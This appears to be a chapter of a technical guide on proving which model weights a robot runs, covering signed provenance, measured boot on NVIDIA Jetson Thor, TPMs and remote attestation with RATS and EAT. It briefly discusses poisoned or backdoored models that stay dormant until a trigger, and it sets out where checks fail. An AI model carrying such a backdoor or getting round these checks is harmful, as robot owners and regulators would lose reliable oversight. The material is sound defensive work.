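If someone has tampered with the build server, malicious code can ship alongside a good model. In 2020, the network-software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added a backdoor to its software during the build. The company had signed the result as usual, and about 18,000 customers received it. In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated build of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library, and put a hidden cryptocurrency miner in its official releases.

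An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't need to compromise the build server. In 2022, three years before NVIDIA began signing models, criminals stole and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with their keys, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them.

### What signed provenance adds

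Signed provenance adds to the maker's signature a record of who trained, converted and tested the model, and with what inputs. SLSA's format for build records gives the hash of the output, the system that produced it, the instructions that system followed and the inputs it used. For the humanoid's VLA, a chain of records might look like this:

| Step | Who signs | Inputs listed | Result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
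| Fine-tuning | Maker's training service | Hashes of the base model, demonstrations and training code | Hash of the 16-bit VLA |
| Quantization | Maker's build service | Hash of the 16-bit VLA, the tool and its settings | Hash of the 4-bit VLA |
| Compilation | Maker's build service | Hash of the 4-bit VLA, the compiler version and the chip | Hash of the compiled file |
| Testing | Outside laboratory | Hash of the compiled file and the test version | Scores |

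A checker can follow the hashes back from the compiled file to the base model, and a missing or swapped version breaks the chain. How far to trust each record depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's lowest build level only requires a record to exist. The next level requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a rogue engineer cannot simply write a false record.

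An AI bill of materials lists the models in a product and the datasets used to train them. Ordinary software bills of materials list a product's libraries, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets as well. An AI bill of materials is mainly useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a public dataset contains poisoned data, the maker can search its bills of materials for every model trained on that dataset and then work out which robots use those models.

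### A true record of a poisoned process

The Ultralytics attack came in two waves, and provenance helped only with the second. In the first, the project's real build service produced the infected releases and issued genuine signed records for them, in which every statement was accurate. In the second, the attackers used a stolen access token to upload releases directly. Those releases lacked the usual signed record, which a careful user could have noticed.

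The same can happen with a model. If the warehouse robot's maker downloads one of the models that Egashira and colleagues describe, quantizes it without tampering and signs an accurate record of doing so, the hashes will all link up, but the robot will still misbehave. In the Binghamton attack, a provenance record could correctly name the poisoned dataset and its supplier, and nobody would have reason to object until the trigger appeared.

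Records can also be incomplete. SLSA requires build inputs to be listed only on a best-effort basis, so a fine-tuning run could use a dataset that isn't listed. If the training ran inside a TEE, the hardware could attest to the inputs used, which would make the list more reliable but wouldn't make the data safer.

### Questions for the signer

CoSAI's and SLSA's guidance, together with the studies above, suggests what a signer at the robot company should be able to answer before approving a model:

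1. Where did the base model, each adapter and each dataset come from, and do their hashes match what the original publishers released?
2. Did the expected build system run the expected instructions? SLSA advises checkers to decide beforehand what a record should contain and then compare, because a record of the wrong build can also carry a valid signature.
3. Could anyone have altered the model between the end of training and now?
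4. Did anyone screen the training data as a whole, or only batch by batch?
5. Can opening any of the files run code?
6. Did the laboratory test the exact file that the robot will load, with the same settings? Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores after quantization cannot replace direct safety tests.
7. Who can use the signing key, and how soon would the company notice if someone else did?

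## Measuring the software and weights from power-on

A report about which weights the humanoid has loaded is only as reliable as the software that started before them, because any of that software could load a different file or give a false hash. The check therefore has to begin when someone switches the robot on. Suppose its AI computer is an NVIDIA Jetson Thor, a module designed for robots. It starts in six stages:

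1. Fixed boot code runs first. The factory built it into the chip, and nobody can change it.
2. A chain of bootloaders follows. It includes a program called MB2, a small trusted operating system called OP-TEE, which runs in a TEE, and UEFI, the kind of start-up firmware that most PCs use.
3. UEFI starts the Linux kernel, the core of the main operating system, through a small loader.
4. The kernel opens the system image, which holds the libraries, settings and most of the programs.
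5. The operating system starts the inference program.
6. The inference program reads the weights into memory.

### Refusing and recording

With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. A Jetson's maker burns a hash of its public keys into the chip's fuses, tiny switches that nobody can reset. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the checks that rely on these fuses end at the bootloader. UEFI then uses a second set of keys to check what it starts.

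With measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the hash in a TPM and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes both processes running side by side on the Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor.

A remote insurer learns little from secure boot about which software a robot is running. A robot that starts may have passed every signature check, or it may have left the factory with secure boot switched off. Even with secure boot on, the robot will accept any version that the maker has signed and hasn't since blocked. Measured boot records which version started, and the TPM can sign that record so that the insurer can check it remotely. But measured boot doesn't stop malicious software from starting, so a careful maker uses both secure boot and measured boot.

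### How a TPM register works

A TPM keeps its measurements in registers, usually 24 of them. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a boot register. It can only "extend" the register by the following rule, where H is a hash function and the double bars again join two values:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ new measurement)

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. It replaces SHA-256 with a rule that multiplies the register's old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. The measurements are 12 for the genuine bootloader, 45 for the trusted operating system and 30 for UEFI.

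| Start-up | Measurements, in order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine software | 12, 45, 30 | 12 | 68 | 31 |
| Altered trusted operating system | 12, 46, 30 | 12 | 69 | 41 |
| Last two stages swapped | 12, 30, 45 | 12 | 53 | 90 |

In the second row, the change at step 2 alters the final value even though UEFI itself is genuine. The third row has the same three measurements as the first, but in a different order, and the final value differs again.

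The toy rule is easy to cheat. In the second row, a final measurement of 20 instead of 30 would bring the register back to 31. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value. Each stage must also measure the next one before running it, so that a malicious program's hash is already in the register when the program starts. The program cannot then remove its hash, and only a restart returns the register to zero.

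The final value shows that something differs, but not what. The start-up software therefore also keeps an event log of every measurement in order. The log can be kept in ordinary storage because a checker repeats the calculation from it and compares the result with the register. If someone has edited the log, the two won't match.

On a Jetson, the TPM can be a program inside OP-TEE (a firmware TPM), and this program isn't running yet when MB2 makes the first measurements. MB2 saves them in a log in memory, and the TPM adds them to register 0 once it starts. The TPM is therefore part of the software being measured, and a tampered OP-TEE could record false measurements. Secure boot has to prevent this by checking OP-TEE's signature before OP-TEE runs, so measured boot on a Jetson with a firmware TPM is only as trustworthy as its secure boot.

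### Where the measurements stop

Standard boot measurements may not cover the model file. For Thor, NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* explains how to calculate the expected value of register 0 from the maker's signed files for MB2, the trusted operating system with its supporting firmware, and UEFI. UEFI then adds its own measurements to other registers. NVIDIA's examples are a settings variable and the boot manager's code. The instructions don't mention the system image, the inference program or the weights.

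Other products stop at about the same place. NVIDIA's manual for a line of network switches describes a register that covers two bootloaders and the kernel, each measured by the program before it. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot* describes signature checks on the company's embedded processors that extend to the kernel, the hardware description and the small temporary file system that Linux uses while starting. Protecting the main file system is a separate item on a checklist for the device's maker.

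This is reasonable for a general-purpose computer, whose owner often installs and changes files. On the warehouse robot, it means two machines with different VLAs can have identical boot registers. An owner who hears that a robot "supports measured boot" should ask for a list of what it measures.

### Extending the record to the weights

Linux already has tools that can close this gap. The main processor does the hashing and sends the TPM only the short result, so the TPM doesn't have to process gigabytes.

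The first tool is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the Linux kernel that hashes files when programs open them. It adds each hash to a log and extends a TPM register, normally number 10, with it. Its standard policy covers programs, libraries, and any files the administrator account reads. If the inference program runs under an ordinary account, as good practice suggests, this policy would miss the weights, so the maker has to add a rule for them. The order in which Linux opens files varies between boots, so register 10 has no single correct value, and a checker has to find the entry for the weights in the log.

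Verified file systems can use dm-verity, which divides a disk partition into blocks, usually of 4 KB, hashes each one, and combines the hashes into one root value, much as a transparency log does. The kernel recomputes the relevant hashes whenever it reads a block and returns an error if they don't match. If the maker signs the root value and the start-up software records it, one short measurement covers every file on the partition, including the weights. But the partition has to be read-only, so a new model needs a new partition image.

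A related feature, fs-verity, does the same for a single file, which suits a robot whose model changes more often than its operating system. Since kernel version 5.19, IMA can record fs-verity's short value for a file instead of hashing the whole file again. Thor's software uses version 6.8, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Series*, which is recent enough, though the maker may still have to enable the feature when building the kernel.

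Third, the inference program can hash the weights as it loads them and send the result to the TPM. Gan and Ghodsi's graphics-processor method also hashes during loading. This leaves less time for the weights to change between hashing and use, because the program hashes the same bytes it is about to run. But a tampered inference program could load one file and report the hash of another, so an earlier stage has to measure the program first.

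The table gives estimated hashing times for the 6 GB VLA, based on the range of published hashing speeds, none of which was measured on a robot's computer.

| Method | When the hashing happens | Cost for 6 GB | If the weights on disk have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Before the program can open the file | 2 to 24 seconds of waiting at each start | IMA records the new hash, or refuses the file if the maker has set it to |
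| dm-verity | Block by block during reading | About 47 MB of stored hashes, and a read-only partition | Reading fails |
| fs-verity with IMA | Once at installation, then block by block during reading | About 47 MB of stored hashes, and a read-only file | Reading an altered block fails, and a replacement file gives a different recorded value |
| Hashing by the loader | During loading | The same 2 to 24 seconds on an ordinary processor, far less on a graphics processor, plus changes to the program | The program records the new hash or stops |

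Even with a verified file system, the kernel must hash the full 6 GB of weights before the robot can move, because a VLA needs all of them. The file system saves some time by letting the kernel hash some blocks while it reads others. It saves much more on a large system image from which the robot uses only a few files.

Thor also has a hardware engine that could compute the SHA hashes instead of the main processor. NVIDIA's feature list doesn't include its speed. Even without the engine, the wait is 24 seconds or less, which is a weak reason to leave the weights out of a start-up check. None of these methods shows that the weights in memory stay unchanged afterwards.

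### Firmware TPMs, separate chips and DICE

A company building a device on NVIDIA's Jetson can use either a separate TPM chip or a firmware TPM. NVIDIA introduced the firmware TPM for the Jetson Orin in 2024, in its JetPack 6.1 software, and promoted it as a way to get a TPM's functions without paying for another chip. Jetson Thor now supports it too.

A TPM proves its identity with a built-in key, called the endorsement key, and a certificate for that key. The manufacturer of a separate TPM chip supplies both, but with a firmware TPM, someone has to create them for every robot. In the process described in NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning*, the factory burns a random 256-bit secret into the chip's fuses. The start-up software combines this secret with the device's serial number and derives further secrets from the result in several steps. The last step mixes in another random number, which the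 factory stored on the device, to produce the seed for the endorsement key. NVIDIA tells device makers to discard their own copy of the fuse secret after making the certificate, because a leak could expose the device's keys.

NVIDIA says that one company commonly designs the TPM set-up, issues the certificates and builds the device. That arrangement is adequate for a warehouse owner worried about hackers, but not for a regulator who suspects the maker, because the maker could issue a valid certificate for an imitation TPM that reports whatever hashes the maker chooses. NVIDIA recommends a specialist outside company for makers that don't want to issue certificates themselves. One such company, SecEdge, offers a firmware TPM with an online activation service for the Orin series, according to *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*. An outside issuer helps the regulator only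 if it is independent of the maker and checks what it certifies.

A software update can also change a firmware TPM's endorsement key. A newer edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that moving from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates one type of endorsement key, so the old certificate no longer matches. Makers have to keep the old TPM software, switch to the other type of key or issue new certificates.

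In June 2026, Infineon announced that it had integrated the OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672, a TPM chip physically separate from the main processor, with Jetson Thor. The chip is certified under two security evaluation schemes, FIPS and Common Criteria. Its identity doesn't depend on the robot's maker, which is what a regulator who distrusts the maker needs. Infineon also protects the chip's firmware updates against future quantum computers, a sensible precaution for a robot that may work for ten years or more.

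A TPM chip records only the hashes that the main processor sends it. If the software isn't set up to measure the VLA, the chip will have no record of it, and if the first measuring program sends false hashes, the record will be false. Infineon says the chip lets operators and regulators verify at any point in a system's life that its software stack is genuine and unmodified, but this overstates what the chip can do unless the maker also sets up the VLA measurement and protects the first measuring program from tampering.

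The small controllers in the humanoid's joints may have no room for a TPM of either kind. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, has a simpler design for them called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each chip contains a secret that only its fixed boot code can read. At power-on, this code hashes the first piece of changeable software and combines the hash with the secret:

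device secret for this start-up = H(chip secret ‖ hash of the first software)

The boot code then locks the chip secret until the next restart and passes on only the combined value. The first program can repeat the step for the second, and so on. Each layer uses its value to create signing keys. If someone alters the software, the device derives a different secret and can no longer sign with the genuine version's key. DICE therefore needs no registers. In contrast, the identity of NVIDIA's firmware TPM doesn't depend on a hash of the software, so it normally survives an update, and the registers have to show what has changed.

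### What the robot's maker has to switch on

A new Jetson board doesn't do most of this by default. In the start-up log of a board without the security settings, which NVIDIA's support staff posted on the company's developer forum, one line reports that the firmware TPM is not enabled. Another warns that the board is using test keys, which are insecure in a shipping product. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* and the TPM instructions together leave the maker with these jobs:

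1. Generate the signing keys and burn their combined hash into the fuses. Thor has room for 16 keys, and NVIDIA recommends creating all of them at once because the maker can burn them only once.
2. Set the fuse bit that enables the firmware TPM.
3. Give each device its own secret, serial number, endorsement key and certificate at the factory. NVIDIA supports only this offline method so far. A method that would issue certificates over a network is due later.
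4. Create the UEFI keys and turn on UEFI Secure Boot, so that UEFI checks the program that loads Linux.
5. Sign and install the software, calculate the expected register values and compare them with those on the device.

The maker then has to add one of the methods for measuring the weights, since none of these steps covers them.

The fourth job is easy to overlook because a board with burned fuses already won't run an unsigned bootloader. But if the maker stops there, the fuse-based scheme doesn't check the Linux kernel, and anyone who can replace the kernel can also replace the weights and the program that hashes them.

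Even a developer who follows the instructions may get an empty record. In *Measured Boot Implementation with OP-TEE and TF-A on Jetson Orin Nano*, a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's forum, nik01flink described adding a separate Infineon TPM to an Orin board. Linux could communicate with the chip, but the registers still held their starting values. NVIDIA's staff answered that Jetson did not yet support separate TPMs, and that OP-TEE and UEFI would each need a driver before the chip could record anything during start-up. Infineon's 2026 announcement concerns Thor, so it doesn't necessarily help owners of older Orin boards.

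The same developer then tried the firmware TPM on a board with burned fuses. In the resulting thread, *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, secure boot and disk encryption worked, and by January 2026 the TPM also responded to commands, but its registers were still empty. The developer had already fixed a software version mismatch that NVIDIA's staff spotted in the start-up log, and had removed a setting that may have stopped the TPM's driver from loading. The developer suspected that the registers might be empty because UEFI Secure Boot was missing. NVIDIA's staff also mentioned that they had a fix for a known fault that had preserved only registers 0 to 7 during early start-up.

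One developer's case shows that a robot can pass its secure boot checks and have a working TPM without recording any measurements. The TPM would still produce a valid signature on a report of the empty registers, so a checker has to compare the register values with the expected ones as well as verify the signature. The case doesn't show how common the problem is, and a robot company can get more help from NVIDIA than a forum provides.

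In the first thread, nik01flink also tried to enable IMA but later gave up, correctly noting that it plays no part in early start-up. IMA is still useful for verifying a model because it works after that stage, and the weights load long after it.

### No confidential computing on Thor's graphics processor

NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors offer confidential computing, which extends a TEE to the graphics processor. Thor's graphics processor belongs to the same Blackwell generation, but according to a reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* on NVIDIA's forum, Thor doesn't appear to support the feature because it is for separate graphics cards only. NVIDIA's list of Thor's software features doesn't include it either. Another forum reply, in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, rules it out for the DGX Spark, a small desktop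 machine that also has a Blackwell graphics processor.

Thor's main processor has a comparable feature in its design, Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA). The thread *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU* quotes Arm, which designed the processor core, as saying that the core supports CCA. The developer who started the thread could not find the firmware settings needed to turn it on.

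For now, Thor's VLA has to run in memory that the main operating system can reach. OP-TEE is available, but it suits small programs such as the TPM, not a 6 GB model that needs the graphics processor. The trusted computing base for any claim about the VLA therefore includes the whole Linux kernel. The planner in the data centre can use confidential computing if its operator rents suitable hardware, so the owner might get stronger evidence about the remote model than about the one that moves the arms.

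### Several processors in one robot

The TPM on the AI computer covers only the software that the AI computer measures. The humanoid also has a safety controller and a processor in each motor drive, each running its own firmware. A complete record needs a measurement from every processor that can move or stop the robot. One usual method is to give a controller its own root of trust, such as DICE, so that it can sign its own report. The other is for the AI computer to record a hash of the controller's firmware and then send the firmware to the controller at every start. This second method works only if the controller stores no other firmware that it could run instead.

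The second way doesn't suit the safety controller, which is there to stop the robot when the AI computer goes wrong. The controller should not get its software from the AI computer, and it needs its own root of trust.

Even the AI module contains more than one processor. In nik01flink's start-up log, a message from the Orin's camera processor shows that it runs its own firmware. This firmware isn't among the files NVIDIA lists for calculating register 0. A fault in it might alter the images that reach the VLA while the VLA's hash stays correct.

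### Older robots with no TPM

Many robots in use have older computers. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* covers the Jetson Xavier series, which has the fuses and the fixed boot code, but NVIDIA's firmware TPM instructions apply only to Orin and Thor. A robot with a Xavier can therefore check signatures at start-up but has no documented firmware TPM to record what ran. NVIDIA has extended the life cycle of one version, the Xavier NX 16GB, to early 2028, so the Xavier won't disappear soon.

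Hospitals have the same difficulty with scanners that run diagnostic models. In the presentation *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek, an executive at the certificate company DigiCert, describes machines that regulators cleared years ago in a fixed configuration and that hospitals cannot easily take out of service. For machines with a TPM, Trzupek proposes recording its register values once, in a known good state, and comparing them with the values from later start-ups. This detects later changes but can't show that the machine was in a good state when the values were first recorded. Someone has to establish that separately, for instance by reinstalling signed software first.

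For machines without a TPM, Trzupek suggests a software imitation or, as a last resort, keys derived from the certificate that the device received at the factory. The presentation acknowledges that this last method proves only the state of files, so it doesn't show what the device loaded. A software imitation has a similar limit if it runs under the robot's main operating system, because an attacker who controls that system can change the imitation's registers. Adding a real TPM to an old robot isn't enough without new start-up firmware, as the Orin case showed.

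Trzupek also points out that makers have standard formats for publishing the expected measurements of firmware, but none for weights and adapters. This gap affects new robots as much as old ones.

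## Requesting evidence from the robot and judging it

A robot that measures its software and weights at start-up stores the results until someone requests them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a general design called RATS for requesting and judging these results. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the design's roles and messages but leaves the choice of chip and protocol to the designer.

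### One exchange, step by step

Besides the attester, verifier and relying party, RATS has two suppliers. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the known-good measurements. Before a shift, an exchange with the warehouse humanoid could go like this:

1. The owner's server, acting as verifier, generates a nonce and sends it to the robot.
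2. The robot's TPM signs its register values together with the nonce. The robot returns this signed report with its event log and the certificate for the signing key.
3. The server checks the signature and then the certificate chain. One authority may vouch for another, but the chain has to end at a key that the owner stored in the server beforehand.
4. The server checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference values.
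5. The server signs a result, which can be a plain pass or fail or a longer list of findings.
6. The dispatch system, acting as relying party, applies its own rules to the result and decides whether to give the robot work.

The server and the dispatch system need separate rules because the server decides whether the evidence is good, and the dispatch system decides what the robot may do based on the result. A robot with slightly old software might be allowed to move crates in an empty aisle but not beside people. The dispatch system should treat a robot as untrusted until a good result arrives, so it should not assign work to a robot that doesn't respond.

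The keys stored in the server determine which robots can pass. If the owner stores only the manufacturer's key, any healthy robot of that make will pass, including someone else's. Birkholz and colleagues describe two narrower choices. The owner can store a key for each robot, or run an endorser that vouches only for the owner's robots. The second is easier with a large fleet.

The humanoid's safety controller and motor drives may sign their own evidence. In RATS, one processor can act as lead attester, collecting the other processors' reports and sending them on together. If the AI computer is the lead attester, malware on it could withhold the safety controller's report but could not forge one without the controller's key.

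The robot can also be the relying party. RATS covers dangerous equipment that accepts commands only from a device or program that has passed attestation. By the same logic, the humanoid could refuse instructions from the planner in the data centre until the planner has proved what it is running.

### Background check or passport

RATS has two basic arrangements for carrying the messages. In the background-check arrangement, the robot gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport arrangement, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier itself, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks.

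| | Background check | Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | The relying party, at each check | The robot, ahead of time |
| Who receives the robot's full evidence | The relying party and the verifier | The verifier only |
| If the verifier is unreachable | No check is possible | An unexpired result still works |

The passport suits a robot that is often offline. A delivery robot could collect a result at its charging dock and show it hours later to a door controller in a basement with no internet connection. The door controller needs only the verifier's public key and a way to tell whether the result has expired. It can also send its own nonce for the robot to sign, which stops another machine from using a copied passport.

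However, a passport only describes the robot as it was at the dock. If the verifier issues a 12-hour passport at 6:00 and someone changes the weights at 7:00, the robot can keep showing a valid passport for another 11 hours. A shorter expiry time reduces this period but leaves the robot without a valid passport sooner.

The warehouse has a third option, because its robots can usually reach a local server even when the internet is down. The dispatch server can act as both verifier and relying party, checking fresh evidence itself. It needs a recent copy of the reference list, but no outside connection during the check. For robots that stay on one site, this is probably better than a passport.

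### What a nonce can and can't date

A nonce shows that the TPM signed the report after the server chose the number. It doesn't show when the robot made the measurements. If the server trusts the robot to report elapsed time correctly, it can put an upper limit on a measurement's age by adding two intervals:

age of measurement ≤ (time of judging − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measuring)

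Suppose the robot hashed its VLA nine hours before signing the report, and the server judges the report two seconds after sending the nonce. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the hash is about nine hours old. A server that checked only the nonce would treat both as fresh. Restarting the robot just before the check would force it to hash the weights again.

A robot can also date its evidence with a signed timestamp, but this requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Or a central server can broadcast a new number to the whole fleet at intervals, and every robot includes the latest one in its reports. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a nonce for each robot, but an attacker who can delay the broadcasts can make old evidence look current.

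### A common format for the report

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a format that any type of device can use for its evidence. The IETF made EAT a Proposed Standard in April 2025. A token is a signed list of claims, each with a name and a value, written either as text (JSON) or in a compact binary form (CBOR). Several of the claims would be useful for a robot:

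- `eat_nonce` holds the nonce, which must contain at least 64 bits of randomness.
- `ueid` identifies the individual device, much like a serial number.
- `dbgstat` gives the state of the debug ports on a five-level scale, from enabled to fully and permanently disabled.
- `uptime` gives the seconds since the last start, which helps to limit the age of start-up measurements.
- `measurements` holds what the device itself measured.
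- `manifests` holds lists that the software's manufacturer wrote.
- `submods` holds claims or complete signed tokens from other parts of the device.

A buyer needs the `measurements` claim to find out what is installed on the device. The `manifests` claim, which is easily confused with it, shows only what the manufacturer meant to install. The `oemboot` claim reports that the device started with software its manufacturer authorised, so a regulator who suspects the manufacturer learns little from it.

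Placing the safety controller's signed token inside the robot's token ties the two together. If they were sent separately, an attacker could replace a controller's bad report with a good one from another robot's controller.

EAT standardises the message but does not require any level of security from the device that writes it. Some devices sign with a key in a TPM and others with a key that only ordinary software protects, so the receiver has to find out which kind it is dealing with. Receivers must also ignore claims they don't understand, unless the application requires them. A general-purpose verifier could therefore receive a token with the wrong weights hash, fail to recognise that claim and pass the robot. To prevent this, the owner has to configure the verifier to require the hash.

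### Three drafts that name the model

EAT has no claim specifically for AI models, though a device could put a weights hash under `measurements`. Three individual drafts submitted to the IETF propose dedicated fields, but none is an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires within six months unless the author renews it.

| Draft | Fields that name the model or its weights | Status in December 2026 |
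|---|---|---|
| draft-messous-eat-ai | `ai-model-id`, `ai-model-hash`, `model-arch-digest` | Version 01, February 2026. Its expiry date, 27 August 2026, has passed, and no later version appears to exist |
| draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt | `model_id`, `model_version`, `model_hash`, with `model_hash_scheme` to explain the hash | Version 02, July 2026. Expires on 6 January 2027 |
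| draft-huang-rats-agentic-eat-cap-attest | `model_fingerprint` | Version 00, June 2025. Expired in December 2025 |

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) fits the humanoid best. Its `ai-model-hash` covers the weights and the architecture, and its `model-arch-digest` covers only the network's structure. Each model gets its own entry, so the VLA and the motor-control model can have separate hashes. If the device reaches a model through a cloud service, the entry can give just a name, which the verifier matches against a statement from the provider.

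The draft gives −44 as the code for the hash function SHA-384, but −44 means SHA-512 in the IETF registry that the draft refers to. A verifier that followed the registry would expect a longer hash and could reject a robot that is running the right model.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer a model gives inside a TEE. The current version supports only Amazon's Nitro and Intel's TDX, so it could work for the planner but not for the Jetson in the robot's torso. On a server with a graphics processor, the receipt covers only the main processor's side. Tsyrulnikov also warns that `model_hash` does not by itself prove that the robot or server loaded the model or ran it.

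The March version of Tsyrulnikov's draft allows three schemes in the `model_hash_scheme` field: hashing a single weights file, joining several files in alphabetical order and hashing the result, or hashing a manifest. The field is needed because a laboratory and a robot that use different schemes will get different values from identical weights.

The expired draft *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) is the weakest for this purpose because its `model_fingerprint` can hold either a hash or an identifier. A maker could comply by entering a product name.

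### Judging the example robot

The table shows the main contents of an invented token from the humanoid next to the list on the owner's server. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Item | Value in the token | Values the server knows | Source of the known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7f3a91c05be2d846 | 7f3a91c05be2d846 | The server itself |
| Debug ports | Permanently disabled | Permanently disabled | The owner's policy |
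| Firmware measurement | c41e | c41e (version 5.2, current), 80f2 (version 5.1, outdated) | The maker |
| VLA hash | 9b07 | 9b07 | The testing laboratory |
| Motor-control model hash | 3ad5 | 3ad5 | The testing laboratory |

This token passes. Changing one item at a time gives three other verdicts. The signature is valid in all four cases.

| Case | Nonce | Firmware | VLA hash | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
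| Match | Current | c41e | 9b07 | Pass |
| Stale nonce | Yesterday's | c41e | 9b07 | Reject the report and ask again |
| Unknown weights | Current | c41e | e6d2 | Fail |
| Outdated firmware | Current | 80f2 | 9b07 | Warning |

The report with the stale nonce may be a genuine one from yesterday. Someone may be replaying it to hide a change, or a network fault may have delayed it. Either way, it doesn't show which weights the robot is running today.

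The unknown weights could be a sabotaged version, a legitimate conversion or a release the laboratory hasn't tested yet, so a person has to find out where the file came from.

The outdated firmware is the maker's own, and the robot's secure boot accepted it. The server can identify it as outdated only because the reference list records which versions are current. If version 5.1 has a flaw that lets an attacker falsify later measurements, the VLA hash is unreliable even though it matches, so some owners would treat this case as a failure.

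*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) reports a similar test on a TPM imitated in software. The test classified a fresh report with the expected measurements as "attested", one with a changed model measurement as "contested", and a replayed one as "expired". It used an invented digest instead of a real model file and did not check a chain of endorsements, so it shows that the logic works but not that a real robot can do this.

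Sokolov's labels are also too coarse for a robot fleet. The draft IETF vocabulary they map onto has separate levels for a warning and a serious failure, but Sokolov's "contested" label covers both. A robot with outdated firmware could therefore get the same label as one with unknown weights, although the owner would need to update the first and investigate the second.

EAT's format for reporting comparisons has four outcomes: success, failure, comparison not run and measurement absent. "Measurement absent" would have correctly described the Orin board whose TPM worked but whose registers were empty. A verifier should not count a missing VLA hash as a pass.

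### Reference values when the maker is the suspect

Birkholz and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply the reference values in most cases. A dishonest maker could add the hash of its faster, untested VLA to the list, and the whole fleet would pass. But RATS allows any organisation to supply reference values, and the verifier's owner can choose whose to accept.

For the weights, the most direct alternative is a hash from an independent laboratory. The laboratory hashes the exact compiled file it tested and signs the hash. The verifier compares only hashes, so the maker doesn't have to show it the weights. But the laboratory has to test and hash every new release for every chip. If the maker updates the VLA weekly and the laboratory needs a month, most robots running a genuine release will fail the check.

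For the surrounding software, an auditor can use a reproducible build, in which the same source code and build instructions always produce the same file, bit for bit. The auditor builds the inference program from source and calculates the reference value without relying on the maker's copy. This requires access to all the source code, but chip suppliers often deliver firmware only in compiled form.

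Reproducible builds are much less useful for weights. Processors that do many sums in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Repeating a training run on the same data therefore rarely gives identical weights. An auditor may be able to reproduce a later conversion, such as quantization, if the tool always gives the same output for the same input.

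The maker can enter every reference value, for both software and weights, in a public transparency log, and verifiers accept only values that appear there. This doesn't stop the maker from entering an untested model, but the laboratory can compare the log with its own records and ask about any hash it has never seen.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers run AI requests that are too large for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a public log with measurements of all the code that the servers run in production. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, so that outside researchers can inspect the measured software. It later released source code for some components and a tool for running the server software on a Mac.

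In RATS terms, the phone is both verifier and relying party. If Apple secretly installed special software on some servers, phones would refuse to send them data unless Apple also put the software's measurement in the log, where researchers could notice it. But Apple designs the servers' chips, vouches for the servers, runs the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. The log makes cheating by Apple much easier to detect, but users still depend on Apple's hardware and the phone's software. Apple also keeps the servers in guarded data centres, whereas a warehouse owner can take a robot apart.

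A regulator who suspects the maker needs an independent verifier as well as independent reference values, because a verification service run by the maker could sign any result. A regulator or insurer could run Veraison, an open-source verifier from a Linux Foundation project. They would still need an agreed format for the reference values, which Birkholz and colleagues left open. A later draft from the IETF's RATS group adds detail about reference values but still doesn't define a format.

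### Releasing the model's key only after a pass

A maker can also use attestation to decide whether a robot can use the model. The maker installs the VLA in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own server. At start-up, a protected part of the robot sends evidence to the maker's service, which releases the key only if the evidence passes. Birkholz and colleagues include this among their standard uses of attestation, with the aim of keeping the model secret, possibly even from the customer who bought the device.

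Key release enforces the check, because a robot with an altered kernel can't read its VLA. The encryption can also protect the weights file from tampering, since many encryption methods detect any change to the encrypted data. With those methods, weights that decrypt correctly are the ones the maker encrypted.

Encrypting the weights has limits on the humanoid. An owner can run a different, unencrypted VLA without the maker's key unless the robot's measured software refuses models from other sources. On a Jetson Thor, a flaw in the Linux kernel could expose the decrypted weights. Encryption also does little for a regulator who suspects the maker, since the maker chooses which model to encrypt and who gets the key.

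An offline robot can't request a key each time it starts. Instead, a TPM can store the key and release it only when the registers hold expected values, which is called sealing. The maker has to plan for updates, because new firmware changes the register values and the TPM won't release the key until someone seals it again to the new values.

### The privacy cost of a permanent identity

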